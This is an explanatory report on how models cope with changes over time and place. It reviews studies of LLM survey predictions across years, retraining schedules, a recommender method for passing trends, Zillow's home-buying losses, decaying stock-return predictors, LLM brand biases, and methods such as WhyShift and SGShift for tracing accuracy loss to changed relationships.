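W = (|F_old(1) − F_new(1)| + ... + |F_old(K−1) − F_new(K−1)|) / (K − 1)

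The distance is 0 if the answers are the same in both years and 1 if everyone moves from one end of the scale to the other. For one question, people in Bangladesh said whether army rule was a good or bad way to govern the country.

| Answer | 1996 | 2018 | Running total, 1996 | Running total, 2018 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very good | 1.0% | 13.1% | 1.0% | 13.1% | 12.1 |
| Fairly good | 5.8% | 25.9% | 6.8% | 39.0% | 32.2 |
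| Fairly bad | 23.1% | 22.2% | 29.9% | 61.2% | 31.3 |
| Very bad | 70.1% | 38.9% | 100% | 100% | 0 |

The average of the first three gaps is 25.2 percentage points, so W = 0.252. Saha and colleagues call any shift of 0.20 or more "very strong". Yet "very bad" was the most common answer in both years, so a test that scored only the most common answer would have shown no change. The most common answer also stayed the same for 68% of the pairs in which opinion shifted.

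A pair counts as shifted if the distance between the two years' surveys is above 0.03, which is about as much as two samples of 500 people can differ by chance. In 80% to 87% of shifted pairs, depending on the model, the predictions for both years were closer to one year's survey than to the other's. Each prediction was closer to its own year's survey in only 9% to 15% of shifted pairs.

A model's predictions can move with opinion and still both be closer to the same year's survey, so those percentages do not show that the predictions stayed still. Suppose opinion moves by 0.06 towards one end of the scale. If the model's predictions also move by 0.06 but are both 0.08 too far in that direction, both are closer to the newer survey even though the model has the change exactly right. This is less likely when opinion has moved a long way, but even for very strong shifts, both predictions were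 closer to the same year's survey in 67% to 79% of pairs.

The size of the predicted change is more direct evidence. For very strong shifts, the models made identical predictions for the two years in between 10% (GPT-5.4) and 33% (DeepSeek-V3) of the pairs. In the rest, the predicted change usually went in the right direction, but the median was 26% to 40% of the real change. The models also predicted a change of more than 0.03 in about a third of the pairs where opinion had hardly moved. So the models do not treat attitudes as strictly permanent, but how much their answers change between years has little to do with how much a particular country changed.

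For small shifts, ignoring the year would have been better. Saha and colleagues counted a pair as accurate if both predictions were within 0.10 of their surveys. For shifts between 0.03 and 0.10, reusing the undated answer for both years was accurate in 48% to 68% of pairs, compared with 44% to 66% for the dated answers. For very strong shifts, reusing one answer must fail, because no answer can be within 0.10 of two surveys that are more than 0.20 apart. The dated answers were accurate in 10% to 20% of these pairs. Naming the older year reduced the error by 0.03 to 0.05 on average, while naming the newer year made almost no difference. The models evidently had some information about past attitudes and used it when those attitudes had changed a lot.

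### Text written after training

Older research on language models and time studied a simpler question, how well a model handles text written after its training data. *Mind the Gap* (2021) called this ability temporal generalisation and argued that researchers should test models on text from after the training period, because people use them on new text. According to *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), which describes language models trained on Polish from before 1918, early studies found that models did worse on later text, that making them larger did not solve the problem, and that further training on newer text recovered only part of the lost performance. *Temporal Generalization* (2025) reports that the decline persisted in models as large as GPT-4 and Gemini.

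More recent results are mixed. Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026), in *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, trained a separate small model on each year of web text and tested it on every other year. These models made more errors than a model trained on the test year itself, and the gap grew steadily with the number of years between training and test. It grew faster for later test years. Part of this comes from how the text was collected. Common Crawl began to cover many more websites in 2017, and the mix of subjects changed sharply that year.

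Thomas and colleagues tested two versions of GPT-5.6, a large current model, on dated tasks. The models scored lower on later material in a task about scientific citations, but higher on later questions about the news. In both tasks, the score for the latest year was the best single predictor of the score for the following year, so an average over many years can mislead a developer whether scores are rising or falling.

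### Why does naming a year help so little?

The training text may contain too little information about what people thought at particular times. *Benchmarking Open-Weight Foundation Models for Global AI Technical Governance* (Hung, 2026) points out that the last few months before a model's training cutoff are thinly covered, because other writers have not yet had time to quote and copy the newest material. That could cause a lag of months, but it can hardly explain why models released in 2026 misjudge surveys from 2018.

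Training text can also contain more old writing than new on a subject. *Asking For An Old Friend* (2026), a study of questions about changing laws, describes a test of eight models on medical questions whose answers had changed as new evidence appeared. The models often gave the outdated answer, and the researchers who ran the test attributed this to the amount of older literature in the training text.

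The results by topic and region in *ChronoCulture* partly support this explanation. For stable attitudes in the World Values Survey, the models were about as accurate for the Middle East and North Africa (72%) as for Western countries (71%). But when opinion shifted by 0.10 or more, they got both years right in 35% of Western pairs and only 16% of Middle Eastern and North African ones. Perhaps people have written more about how Western attitudes changed. The amount of text cannot be the only cause, though. Four of the five largest errors among the undated answers in Daryani and colleagues' study were for Thailand, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan, and most of these have plenty of text online in their own languages.

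For large shifts, the models predicted the direction correctly in 94% of pairs about family life but only about half of those about democracy or social inequality. One possible explanation is that more has been written about changes in the family. Another is that the models predict that attitudes will become more liberal everywhere, which would often be right for family life but wrong for attitudes to army rule in Bangladesh.

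Saha and colleagues tried to avoid testing a model on countries it had learned nothing about. They first asked every question without a year and measured how far the answer was from the closest survey of any year. For each model, they kept the 75% of question-country pairs with the smallest distances. This filter makes it unlikely that a general lack of information about a country explains the results. A lack of dated text could still explain them, because a model that had learned only about the 1990s would pass the filter if its answer was close to a survey from the 1990s.

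Another explanation is that the model learned an average of several decades' attitudes, as the gift shop's model did with a year of undated sales, and repeats it whatever year the user names. This would explain the identical predictions. It would also fit the undated answers in *ChronoCulture*, which are not closely tied to any period. Llama's answers matched the newest survey in 55% of cases with two surveys and 36% of cases with three or more, while random choice would give 50% and 31%.

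If Llama's answers blended opinion from different years, they should fall between the oldest and newest surveys, and so match the intermediate ones more often than chance. They did so slightly less often than chance, in 35% of cases against an expected 38%. Large errors could hide a blend, because an answer well outside the range of the surveys will usually be closest to the first or the last. But a fixed blend cannot explain why naming the older year helped when opinion had changed a lot.

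The remaining possibility is that the models make poor use of the date. Daryani and colleagues warn that a model may contain information about a country's past that merely mentioning the year does not bring out. In the experiment with oven temperatures, models chose the right units far more often when the prompt told them to work out the user's background first. Both studies of attitudes required the models to return only numbers, so the models could not write down what had changed in a country before estimating the percentages. A simple test would be to ask them to do so. If their answers then followed the surveys more closely, the models already had the information but had not been using it.

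The most plausible account at present combines the last two explanations: the model starts from a blended answer and adjusts it too little for the date. Models trained on separate periods could help test this. *Wieszcz-XIX* mentions ChronoGPT, a series of models, one for each year from 1999 to 2024, each trained only on text available by that year. If their answers followed the surveys from year to year, the text would contain the changes, and the fault would lie in how a model trained on all the years together uses the date. If they did not, better prompts alone would be unlikely to help, and developers would have to give the model dated survey results.

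## What happens when a model learns a passing market trend?

National attitudes usually take years to change, but shoppers can change their minds within a week. A shop gets new sales records every day, so its owner can keep retraining a model to follow shoppers' preferences. The difficulty is deciding how much weight to give the newest records.

Suppose the gift shop's ledger now has dates but covers only four weeks. Plain boxes sell at 30% throughout, while red boxes sell at 30% in the first two weeks and 60% in the last two. At least four causes could explain these records.

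| Possible cause | What happens to red boxes next | What would identify the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Season: a festival is near | Sales fall after it and rise again next year | Last year's ledger |
| Promotion: red boxes are cheaper | Sales fall when the price goes back up | A price column |
| Fad: a popular video showed red boxes | Sales fall at some unknown time | Later sales |
| Lasting change: families who prefer red moved to town | Sales stay at 60% | Later sales |

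A more complete ledger would show a season or a promotion, but it would not distinguish a fad from a lasting change until the fad ended. The owner might learn something before then by asking customers why they want red.

### Retraining too seldom or too often

If the owner trains a model once, on the last two weeks of data, it will keep predicting 60% for red boxes after a festival or promotion ends, until somebody retrains it.

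The owner could instead retrain the model every evening on that day's sales alone. Suppose the shop puts out 20 red boxes each morning and each has a 30% chance of selling that day. The share that sells will vary by luck, with a standard deviation of about 10 percentage points, and the model's predictions will vary with it. If a one-day discount raises that share to 60%, the model will predict 60% for the next day, when the discount is over.

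Averaging the last 30 days reduces the variation due to luck to about 2 points, and a one-day discount raises the prediction by only 1 point. But if red boxes become permanently more popular, the prediction will reach only 40% after 10 days and take the full 30 to reach 60%. The best number of days to average depends on how often lasting changes happen, which a short ledger cannot show.

The weight a model gives to new records matters more than how often it is retrained. A model retrained every night on five years of sales would hardly react to yesterday's. Many online shops instead use incremental training, where they continue training the existing model on the newest day's or hour's records. This can give a brief trend a lot of influence.

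Frequent retraining may also be unnecessary. In *On the retraining frequency of global forecasting models*, Zanotti (2025) compared schedules ranging from continuous retraining to none. He tested ten kinds of model on daily sales from ten Walmart stores between 2011 and 2016, and on weekly sales from 46 mostly online retailers between 2020 and 2024. Retraining less often cost less, and the forecasts stayed about as accurate.

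Old trends may still be harmful. This kind of forecasting model takes a product's past sales as input. If it has learned that next week usually resembles the last few weeks, its forecasts will follow a change in sales without retraining. A model that has learned "red boxes sell at 60%" cannot adjust in this way. Zanotti's results are also averages over thousands of products, so we can learn little from them about a sudden break that affects many products at once.

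### Training a recommender to ignore short-lived changes

In *ELBO_TDS*, Zhu, Fu and colleagues (2025) tried to keep the benefits of incremental training while making a model react less to passing changes. Two of the five researchers work at Shopee, an online marketplace. The team used 40 days of records from a large shopping site that ranks products by a model's predictions of what a user will click on, add to the cart or buy.

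The researchers divide the influences on a purchase into stable and time-varying factors. A product's category and a user's long-term preferences are stable, while promotions, recent sales counts and how prominently the site shows a product vary over time. For example, few people buy an overpriced luxury item on an ordinary day, but many may buy it during a heavily advertised sale. A model trained on ordinary days will predict too few purchases during the sale.

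Zhu and colleagues used two measures of how much the site's 206 features vary. The coefficient of variation is a feature's standard deviation divided by its mean. The Jensen–Shannon divergence compares a feature's distributions on two days and is zero if they are identical. All the features fluctuated, some much more than others, but the differences did not build up much from day to day. They concluded that, within a limited period, features fluctuate around a stable core.

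Their method imitates these fluctuations by making four altered copies of each training record:

- It sorts numerical features, such as sales counts, into ranges of equal width and moves a value up or down by at most two ranges.
- It hides each entry in a user's history, such as a past purchase, with a probability of 20%.
- It blanks out categorical features, such as a product's type, at the same rate.

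Each copy has only a random subset of its features altered, because changing everything at once would produce unrealistic records.

The network converts the features x of a user and a product into an internal description z, which it uses to predict the outcome y. Ideally, training would maximise the probability of the features and outcomes given the stable factors s. Nobody can observe s, so the researchers maximise a lower bound on the logarithm of this probability, called an evidence lower bound, or ELBO. In simplified notation, with one x and one z covering both user and product:

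log p(x, y | s) ≥ E[log p(x|z) + log p(y|z) + log p(z|s) − log q(z|x)]

E is an average over descriptions drawn from q(z|x), the distribution that the network assigns to a record. The researchers fix the spread of this distribution, which makes the last term a constant that training can ignore. The other three terms lead to the loss that training minimises:

loss = L_pred + α (L_recon + L_prior)

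L_pred, from log p(y|z), is the usual prediction error on the unaltered records only. L_prior, from log p(z|s), is the average squared distance between the descriptions of the altered copies and their mean. If four copies have the one-number descriptions 0.8, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.2, the mean is 1.0 and L_prior is 0.02. Reducing this term makes the description less sensitive to the random changes.

On its own, L_prior would be lowest if the network gave every user and product the same description. L_recon, from log p(x|z), prevents this by penalising descriptions from which a second network cannot reconstruct the original features. For instance, many users like iPhones, but some will pay any price for the newest one, and a description that included only "likes iPhones" would lose this difference. The factor α sets the weight of these two terms relative to the prediction error.

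Each model learned from earlier records and was tested on the next period. The experiments also used KuaiRand-1K, a public dataset of a thousand users' likes and follows. The table shows each model's AUC, which measures how well it ranked the cases.

| Data and outcome | Ordinary incremental training | With the new method |
|---|---|---|
| Public data, likes | 0.905 | 0.911 |
| Public data, follows | 0.782 | 0.826 |
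| Shopping site, clicks | 0.800 | 0.804 |
| Shopping site, additions to cart | 0.850 | 0.854 |
| Shopping site, purchases | 0.890 | 0.893 |

Training on altered records without the new loss raised the AUC for follows to only 0.795 and slightly lowered it for likes, so the loss itself contributes to the gains. On the shopping data, altering the numerical features helped most and altering the categorical features helped least. Three methods that search for relationships that hold in every period did worse on this data than ordinary training, with AUCs of about 0.84 for purchases.

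In a two-week live test, the site used the new method for some of its traffic and ordinary incremental training for the rest. The value of goods sold per user was 2.33% higher with the new method, and human ratings of relevance were 0.2% higher. During a major promotion, the ordinary system's hourly AUC dropped sharply, while the new system's stayed steadier and recovered faster. Making four copies increased training time per batch by about 60% but barely affected prediction time.

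The developers tested their own system, and the paper gives neither a margin of error nor the number of users. Sales per user can vary a lot because a few people make very large purchases, so the 2.33% gain is promising but imprecise. Part of the gain may also come from better predictions on ordinary days.

### What if tastes do not return to normal?

The evidence for a stable core is weaker than it sounds. Zhu and colleagues call products stable partly because, for most of them, the three-day average click rate has a coefficient of variation below 4. That limit is loose, since a product that received clicks in only one of sixteen three-day periods would have a coefficient of 3.9. Most products may be far steadier than that, but the limit does not show it. The data also cover only forty days, which is too short to include a full year of seasons, and a two-month fad would look like part of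 the core.

A lasting change in taste would break the assumption. If a product becomes permanently more popular, L_prior will still push the model towards similar descriptions for its old and new sales figures, as if the difference were noise. This probably does little harm on the shopping site, where α is only 0.001 and the prediction error still comes from the newest real purchases. But the paper does not measure how quickly the model adapts. The promotion in the live test was a favourable case because promotions end and sales can then return to normal. A harder test would follow products that became popular and stayed that way.

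The altered copies also change only the features, not the outcomes, so they mainly imitate covariate shift. In a real promotion, the same user may buy a product they would have ignored the day before. A model that relies less on fluctuating features may perform better under this kind of concept shift, but the method does not train the model for it directly.

### Zillow's house-buying programme

A company that buys houses can lose much more money by overreacting to a trend than a recommender that loses a sale. Zillow, an American property website, bought, repaired and resold homes through a programme called Zillow Offers. In February 2021 it began using its pricing model, the Zestimate, to make initial offers in some markets. The Zestimate estimated the current value of more than 100 million homes, according to an order of the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington (2022).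 To make a profit, Zillow also had to predict prices three to six months ahead.

In November 2021 Zillow Group announced that it would close its home-buying programme. It reported a write-down of about $304 million for the third quarter because it had bought homes for more than it now expected to sell them for. It expected to lose another $240 million to $265 million in the fourth quarter.

In its letter to shareholders, Zillow blamed its price forecasts. According to WRAL TechWire, the company had aimed to keep its result per home within 2 percentage points of its target. ZDNet's *Zillow says difficulty of forecasting, huge capital need felled home buying business* quotes the company as saying that prices had differed from the forecasts "in both directions". Zillow expected to lose 5% to 7% per home in the fourth quarter, about 12 points worse than its second-quarter result. It attributed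 the errors to the pandemic, a temporary freeze in the housing market and then an unprecedented rise in prices.

Fortune (2021) suggests that Zillow may have expected the surge in demand to continue. In May 2021, 48% more homes priced between $250,000 and $500,000 sold than a year earlier, but this growth later fell to about 3%. Some of the 48% increase was probably a rebound, since May 2020 was early in the pandemic. Other forecasters had trouble too. Ali Wolf, chief economist at the housing research firm Zonda, said that "COVID broke our models" in Builder's *Zillow to Exit iBuyer Space, Shutter Zillow Offers Program*.

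Investors suing Zillow instead blame its managers for much of the overpayment. They allege that the pricing model at first underestimated how fast prices were rising, so Zillow's offers were too low and it missed its buying targets. The company then began "Project Ketchup". An order of the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington (2024) recounts the allegation that this project added "overlays" to the prices set by the algorithm and Zillow's analysts. Midpage, a website that summarises court cases, gives the alleged increase as 4 to 8 percentage points. If this is right, the overlays could explain between a third and two thirds of the 12-point swing. The same summary mentions renovation backlogs, which raised Zillow's costs while it held the homes.

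No court has decided whether these allegations are true. Law360's *Jaeger v. Zillow Group Inc et al* reports that a judge has scheduled the trial for September 2027. Zillow's statements are good evidence that its forecasts failed, but they do not show that a model mistook a temporary boom for a permanent one. According to the investors, the model was too slow to follow the boom, and managers overcorrected just before the boom weakened.

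### Stock patterns that disappear when traders use them

Some market patterns end because people discover them. If every shop in town learned that red boxes sell well before Lunar New Year and stocked more of them, each shop might sell a smaller share of its red boxes. A study of the stock market has measured a similar effect.

McLean and Pontiff (2016), in *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, examined 97 predictors of stock returns from 80 published studies. One of these is momentum, the tendency of shares that have recently risen to keep rising. For each predictor, McLean and Pontiff calculated the return from buying the most promising fifth of stocks and betting against the least promising fifth. They compared the returns in three periods: the years the original study analysed, the time between the end of its data and publication, and the years after publication.

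Over the periods covered by the original studies' data, the average return was 0.58% a month. Compared with that average, returns were 26% lower after the data ended but before publication, and 58% lower after publication. These estimates compare each predictor with its own earlier returns, so they do not simply reflect a different mix of predictors in each period.

The period between the end of the original data and publication helps to separate the effect of chance from that of trading. A predictor that worked only by luck should stop working as soon as the original data end, but most traders will not hear of a predictor until it is published. Some may have learned of the research early, so McLean and Pontiff treat the 26% fall in this period as the most that chance can explain. They attribute at least the remaining 32 percentage points to traders who acted on the published findings.

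Other results also suggest that trading reduced the returns. After publication, investors traded the stocks involved more heavily and bet more against those the predictor ranked low. The returns fell less where trading was costly or risky. If the returns had been a reward for taking risks, publication should have made no difference, because investors would still have wanted that reward.

The exact split is uncertain. In an earlier draft, McLean and Pontiff (2013) used 82 predictors and found declines of about 10% before publication and 35% after it. The 10% was too small to distinguish from zero. The estimated role of chance evidently depends a good deal on the predictors and years included.

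Researchers, not machine-learning models, found these patterns, but a model that searches price records for profitable rules faces the same problems. Testing the model on later data would catch many of the patterns that arose by chance, but it would not show how much a genuine pattern will weaken once competitors start using it, because they have not yet done so.

### Recommending products in another country

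A retailer that expands abroad often has many sales records at home and few in the new market. *Data Optimisation for a Deep Learning Recommender System* (2021) tested whether records from one country can help predict purchases in another. It found that buying habits tended to be more alike in countries that were close together. Germany was most similar to Austria and the Netherlands, and China to South Korea and Japan. Models trained on foreign purchases differed significantly in accuracy from models trained on local ones, and their accuracy depended on which country supplied the data.

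The usual approach is to combine foreign and local records. Bonab, Aliannejadi and colleagues (2021), in *Cross-Market Product Recommendation*, first train a model on a market with plenty of data, then copy it for the new market and adjust the copy with local records. *Market-Aware Models for Efficient Cross-Market Recommendation* (2023) proposes a single model that gives each product a description shared by all markets and adds a part specific to each market. When trained on all markets together, this model did as well as or better than models that ignored the market. The shared description can help only as far as the product appeals to people in similar ways across countries, and the market-specific part still needs some local sales.

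### Which brands do language models recommend?

A language model learns about products mainly from text, which may cover some countries' brands more than others. In *Auditing Preferences for Brands and Cultures in LLMs*, Rienecker, Mpofu and colleagues (2026) put 2,070 English questions to GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3, working from Sweden in March 2025. The questions covered ten subjects, from laptops to wine regions, and reflected different priorities, such as saving money or protecting the environment. The researchers recorded the first five recommendations in each answer.

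The same names kept appearing whatever the user's priorities. Tesla was among the five names in about 90% of the answers about electric cars from all three models. In GPT-4o's answers about running shoes, American brands typically appeared about four times as often as European ones and seven times as often as Asian ones, although the world's ten largest brands by sales included four American, three European and three Asian companies. GPT-4o and Gemini both significantly favoured American names over European ones in all eight subjects where Rienecker and colleagues made this comparison. But Samsung led for smartphones in all three models, and DeepSeek recommended European cities for a weekend more often than American ones.

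World sales are an imperfect standard, because many people who ask in English are probably American, and favouring American brands could be a reasonable guess about them. It was still a poor guess for a customer in Stockholm. Gemini named Verizon in 88% of its answers about telecommunications, but Verizon is an American network and of little use there. All three models are also old now.

The developer's country seems to matter as well. *Cultural Encoding in Large Language Models* (2026) compared Chinese models with international ones on 1,909 English questions. Chinese models mentioned Chinese brands in 96.8% of the relevant answers, compared with 31.2% for international models. They also mentioned Western brands more often, but the difference was much smaller (81.3% compared with 72.1%), so naming more brands overall explains little of the gap for Chinese brands.

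In *The Language of the Question Selects the Market*, Żatuchin (2026) set out to separate the effects of language and location by asking ChatGPT to recommend accounting software for freelancers. He used internet connections in Germany, Norway, Turkey and Estonia, asked each question six times and did not log in. When he asked in the country's official language, only 1 of 24 answers included a global product, and the rest named only local ones. When he asked in English from Turkey and Estonia, none of the 12 answers named a local product.

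Location had an effect too. When asked in Turkish from Berlin, ChatGPT answered in Turkish but mostly recommended German products. When asked in Russian from Tallinn, it named an Estonian product in four of six answers and never named a Russian one. In two of the six English answers from Tallinn, it noted that the user was in Estonia and that local tax rules favoured a local system, then listed only foreign products. This is the same kind of failure as in the oven temperature experiment.

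The effect did not extend to project management software, where ChatGPT recommended no local product in any language, although such products exist. Żatuchin suggests that accounting software differs because it has to follow national tax rules, but two kinds of software are too few to establish this. He also cannot rule out that ChatGPT searched the web and found different pages in each language. He runs a company that sells such measurements. Six answers per question give only a rough estimate, but a change from no local products to local products in every answer is unlikely to be luck.

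Language models may also favour the brands of a particular period. *Incumbent Advantage* (2026) gave three models lists of ten skincare products that differed only in brand name, with one real brand and nine fictional ones. The models recommended the real brand in all 670 valid trials, compared with about 67 expected by chance. Preferring a familiar name is reasonable when nothing else distinguishes the products. But a real brand launched after a model's training data end would be as unfamiliar to the model as an invented one, so it might face the same disadvantage until a newer model or a web search included it. The experiment did not test real new brands, so it did not measure the size of this disadvantage.

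## How can a drop in accuracy be traced to a changed relationship?

A model may make more errors in a new country or year because it learned a local pattern, or because the new context contains more of the cases that it always got wrong. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) describes a way to estimate how much each cause adds to the error. The method requires records with known outcomes from both the original context (the source, P) and the new one (the target, Q).

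### Changing one thing at a time

Suppose a school builds a model to predict whether students will submit their homework online. Its only input is whether a student has internet at home, and it predicts that connected students will submit and the others won't. In this town, 80% of students are connected. The model is wrong about 10% of the connected students and 20% of the others, so its total error is 0.8 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.20 = 0.12.

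A school in another town adopts the model. Only 20% of its students are connected, and the model is still wrong about 10% of them. But it is wrong about 40% of the others, because the town library has free computers and many students submit their homework from there. The total error is 0.2 × 0.10 + 0.8 × 0.40 = 0.34.

Both the mix of students and the behaviour of unconnected students have changed. To isolate the effect of behaviour, one can hold the mix fixed, but the result depends on which mix. With the first town's students, the change in behaviour adds 0.04 to the error, and with the second town's students it adds 0.16. Cai and colleagues use a mix that gives most weight to the kinds of case that are common in both places. If p(x) and q(x) are the shares of cases with input x in the source and the target, the shared distribution S is

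s(x) ∝ p(x) q(x) / (p(x) + q(x))

The sign ∝ means that the results still have to be rescaled to add up to one. Here the formula gives 0.8 × 0.2 / (0.8 + 0.2) = 0.16 for connected students and the same for unconnected ones, so S is half and half. The total error can now move from its old value to its new one in three steps:

| Mix of students | Behaviour | Error | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source (80% connected) | Source | 0.12 | |
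| Shared (50% connected) | Source | 0.15 | 0.03 |
| Shared (50% connected) | Target | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Target (20% connected) | Target | 0.34 | 0.09 |

Only the 0.10 comes from the changed relationship between internet access and homework. The 0.03 arises because unconnected students were already harder to predict in the first town and S contains more of them. The 0.09 comes from the rest of the change in the mix. In general, if R_P(x) and R_Q(x) are the model's average errors on cases with input x in the source and the target, and E is an average over the distribution written beside it, then

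rise in error = (E_S[R_P] − E_P[R_P]) + (E_S[R_Q] − E_S[R_P]) + (E_Q[R_Q] − E_S[R_Q])

The changed relationship accounts for 45% of the rise in this example, but it would account for 18% with the source mix and 73% with the target mix. Any such percentage therefore depends on how S is chosen. Cai and colleagues tried other formulas, such as the smaller of p(x) and q(x), and found that their conclusions changed little. In the homework example, that formula also gives an even split.

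Real records have too many inputs to list the share of every combination, so Cai and colleagues train a second model, a domain classifier, to tell from the inputs alone whether a record comes from the source or the target. They weight each source record by the estimated probability that a record with those inputs came from the target, and each target record by the probability that it came from the source. With equal numbers of records from both towns, a connected student in the source gets a weight of 0.2 and an unconnected one gets 0.8. Among 100 source students, the 80 connected ones then count as 16, and so do the 20 unconnected ones, which reproduces the even split. The weighted average errors give the two middle rows of the table.

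### Checking the method on known causes

To test the decomposition, Cai and colleagues created shifts with known causes. They trained a model on census data from West Virginia to predict whether people had a job, leaving out education. People in Maryland tend to have more education, which affects employment, so the same recorded inputs should go with different outcomes there. Accuracy was 70% in West Virginia and 61% in Maryland. The method attributed 6.3 points of the loss to a changed relationship, with a standard error of about 1 point, and 2.1 points to the different mix of people. A new model that included education reached 70% in Maryland.

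In the opposite case, a model trained only on people aged 25 or under was tested on the general population. The method attributed about 17 points of the drop in accuracy to the change in the mix of people and almost none to a changed relationship.

The answer also depends on how one describes the inputs. Cai and colleagues compared two neural networks that classify land use in satellite images from different years and regions. They decomposed each network's drop in accuracy using its internal descriptions of the images instead of the images themselves. For the ordinary network, the whole 7.4-point drop came from a change in the mix of descriptions. The other network had been trained to make its descriptions of source and target images indistinguishable. Its accuracy fell by about as much, 7.0 points, but 5.3 of those points came from a changed relationship. Both networks had the same images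 and labels, so making the descriptions alike had only moved the loss from one part of the decomposition to another.

### Seven moves between places and years

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, used the decomposition to measure how often changed relationships cause losses in practice. Their benchmark, WhyShift, contains five datasets: three from a large American census survey, one on road accidents and one on taxi rides. They tested 22 training methods in more than 86,000 configurations. They used XGBoost to divide up the losses. This popular method combines many decision trees, each sorting records with a series of simple questions.

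| Prediction | Source and target | Points lost | Share from changed relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income of at least $50,000 | California to Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% |
| Change of address | Mississippi to Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% |
| Taxi ride over 30 minutes | New York City to Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% |
| Public health insurance | Nebraska to Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% |
| Severe road accident | California to Oregon | 21.6 | 60% |
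| Public health insurance | New York, 2010 to 2017 | 6.4 | 13% |
| Income of at least $50,000 | Younger to older Californians | 11.2 | 0% |

Liu and colleagues created the last shift by changing the age mix within one state, so 0% is the result one would hope for. The move from 2010 to 2017 is the only real shift in which a change in the mix of people caused most of the loss. The benchmark's only comparison over time covers one prediction in one state, which is too little to conclude that time changes relationships less than distance does. Liu and colleagues also picked the rows to show a wide range of shifts, so the table does not represent a typical move.

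The paper gives two versions of its overall figure for how often changed relationships were the main cause of a drop in accuracy. The introduction gives 80% of 169 source-target pairs that lost more than 8 points, while the results section gives 87.2% for what seem to be the same pairs. The number 169 is also doubtful, because it is the number of all possible pairs in the six real settings, and one of those pairs lost only 6.4 points. The 87.2% doesn't match a whole number of pairs out of 169 either, since 147 pairs would be 87.0% and 148 would be 87.6%. It would fit 41 pairs out of 47, for example.

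The exact share is therefore uncertain, but either figure is a large majority. *Explaining Concept Shift with Interpretable Feature Attribution* (Lyu, Turcan and Wilder, 2026) cites a later revision of the paper as evidence that concept shift is the main contributor to losses across many datasets. All the WhyShift data concern economics and transport, so the proportions may differ in medicine or education.

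Even a large share does not mean that training on target data would recover the loss. In the second town, 60% of unconnected students still don't submit their homework online, so "won't submit" remains the best yes-or-no prediction for them. A model trained there would make the same predictions and the same errors. (A model that gives probabilities would improve, because it could raise its estimate for these students from 20% to 40%.)

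Liu and colleagues measure the possible improvement with what they call relative regret:

relative regret = (source model's error in the target / lowest possible error in the target) − 1

For the homework model, regret is 0.34/0.34 − 1 = 0. The researchers found low regret in five popular tests that train a model on one demographic group, such as white men, and apply it to another, such as non-white women. They take this as a sign that the relationship is largely the same across those groups. But in the homework example the relationship changed and regret was still zero, so low regret is good evidence only that a new model would not help much.

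### Finding the people affected

A changed relationship usually affects some people more than others. Liu and colleagues find them as follows:

1. Train a domain classifier and weight the records from both places to match the shared distribution S.
2. Train one model on the weighted source records and another on the weighted target records.
3. For every record, calculate the difference between the two models' predictions.
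4. Fit a small decision tree that predicts this difference from the inputs, and select the groups in which it is large.

The weighting matters because a model trained on Californians may make poor predictions for kinds of people who are rare in California. Without the weighting, the comparison could not separate those errors from real differences in how income relates to age, education and work.

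Liu and colleagues applied the procedure to 20,000 people in California and 4,000 in Puerto Rico. It selected women aged 31 or over with a college education who worked 35 to 49 hours a week in fields such as management, finance, law and education. When they used neural networks instead of XGBoost, the procedure selected a similar group, college-educated women aged 39 or over who worked at least 36 hours a week.

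The tree could not show why these women's incomes differed between the two places. The researchers reasoned that such jobs require good communication, and that most people in Puerto Rico mainly speak Spanish, while California's main language is English. Their data did not include language, so they added each person's English proficiency from the original survey. After this addition, the loss of accuracy in Puerto Rico fell from 10.3 points to 2.1.

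This striking improvement does not prove that English explains the difference in incomes. If Californians who speak little English tend to earn less, the model may have learned to predict low incomes for such people. That would raise accuracy in Puerto Rico even if incomes there are lower for other reasons. Comparing the incomes of Puerto Ricans who speak English well with those of others in the same occupation who speak it poorly would help show whether English explains the difference. Liu and colleagues call the case an illustration, not a rigorous analysis.

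Adding English proficiency made no significant difference when a model was moved from California to South Dakota. An early version of the paper by Liu and colleagues reports that accuracy fell by 9.9 points in this move and that changed relationships accounted for 65% of the loss. Something else must have differed between the two states, and a developer would have to look for it separately.

An average drop in accuracy can also hide a much larger drop in one group. Singh, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Who experiences large model decay and why?*, therefore first test whether accuracy has fallen unacceptably far in any subgroup. If it has, they look for the variables that explain the drop.

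### Naming the inputs whose effect changed

Lyu and colleagues argue that training two separate models and subtracting their predictions is a poor way to find which inputs matter. The difference contains both models' errors, and the target model is usually less accurate because it has fewer records to learn from.

Their method, SGShift, keeps the source model and learns only a correction to it from the target records. For a yes-or-no outcome, the corrected prediction is

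log-odds in the target = source model's log-odds + δ₁x₁ + δ₂x₂ + ...

Each correction δ is the change in the effect of one input. Training minimises the prediction error in the target plus a penalty, λ(|δ₁| + |δ₂| + ...). Every non-zero correction adds to the penalty, so most stay at exactly zero, and the inputs with non-zero corrections are the ones whose effect seems to have changed. In the homework example, the odds that an unconnected student submits are 1:4 in the first town and 2:3 in the second. The correction multiplies these odds by about 2.7 (slightly less with the penalty) and does not change the odds for connected students.

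A variant called SGShift-K guards against false discoveries. It adds a synthetic copy of each input, known as a knockoff, which is correlated with the other inputs in the same way as the original but has no connection of its own with the outcome. If the correction for the original is no larger than the correction for its copy, the apparent change is probably noise.

To compare methods, Lyu and colleagues changed the effects of randomly chosen inputs in three hospital datasets, so they knew which inputs each method should identify. They used AUC to measure how well each method ranked those inputs above the others.

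| Method | AUC, few inputs changed | AUC, most inputs changed |
|---|---|---|
| WhyShift's decision tree | 0.67–0.76 | 0.52–0.74 |
| Difference in feature attributions | 0.76–0.82 | 0.60–0.86 |
| SGShift | 0.79–0.92 | 0.71–0.89 |
| SGShift-K | 0.86–0.99 | 0.82–0.95 |

In the hospital cost data, SGShift-K found over half of the changed inputs with 100 target records, and more than 85% with 500. The comparison somewhat favours SGShift, because the researchers created the changes by adjusting the effects of individual inputs, the kind of change it looks for. WhyShift's tree is instead meant to find groups of people.

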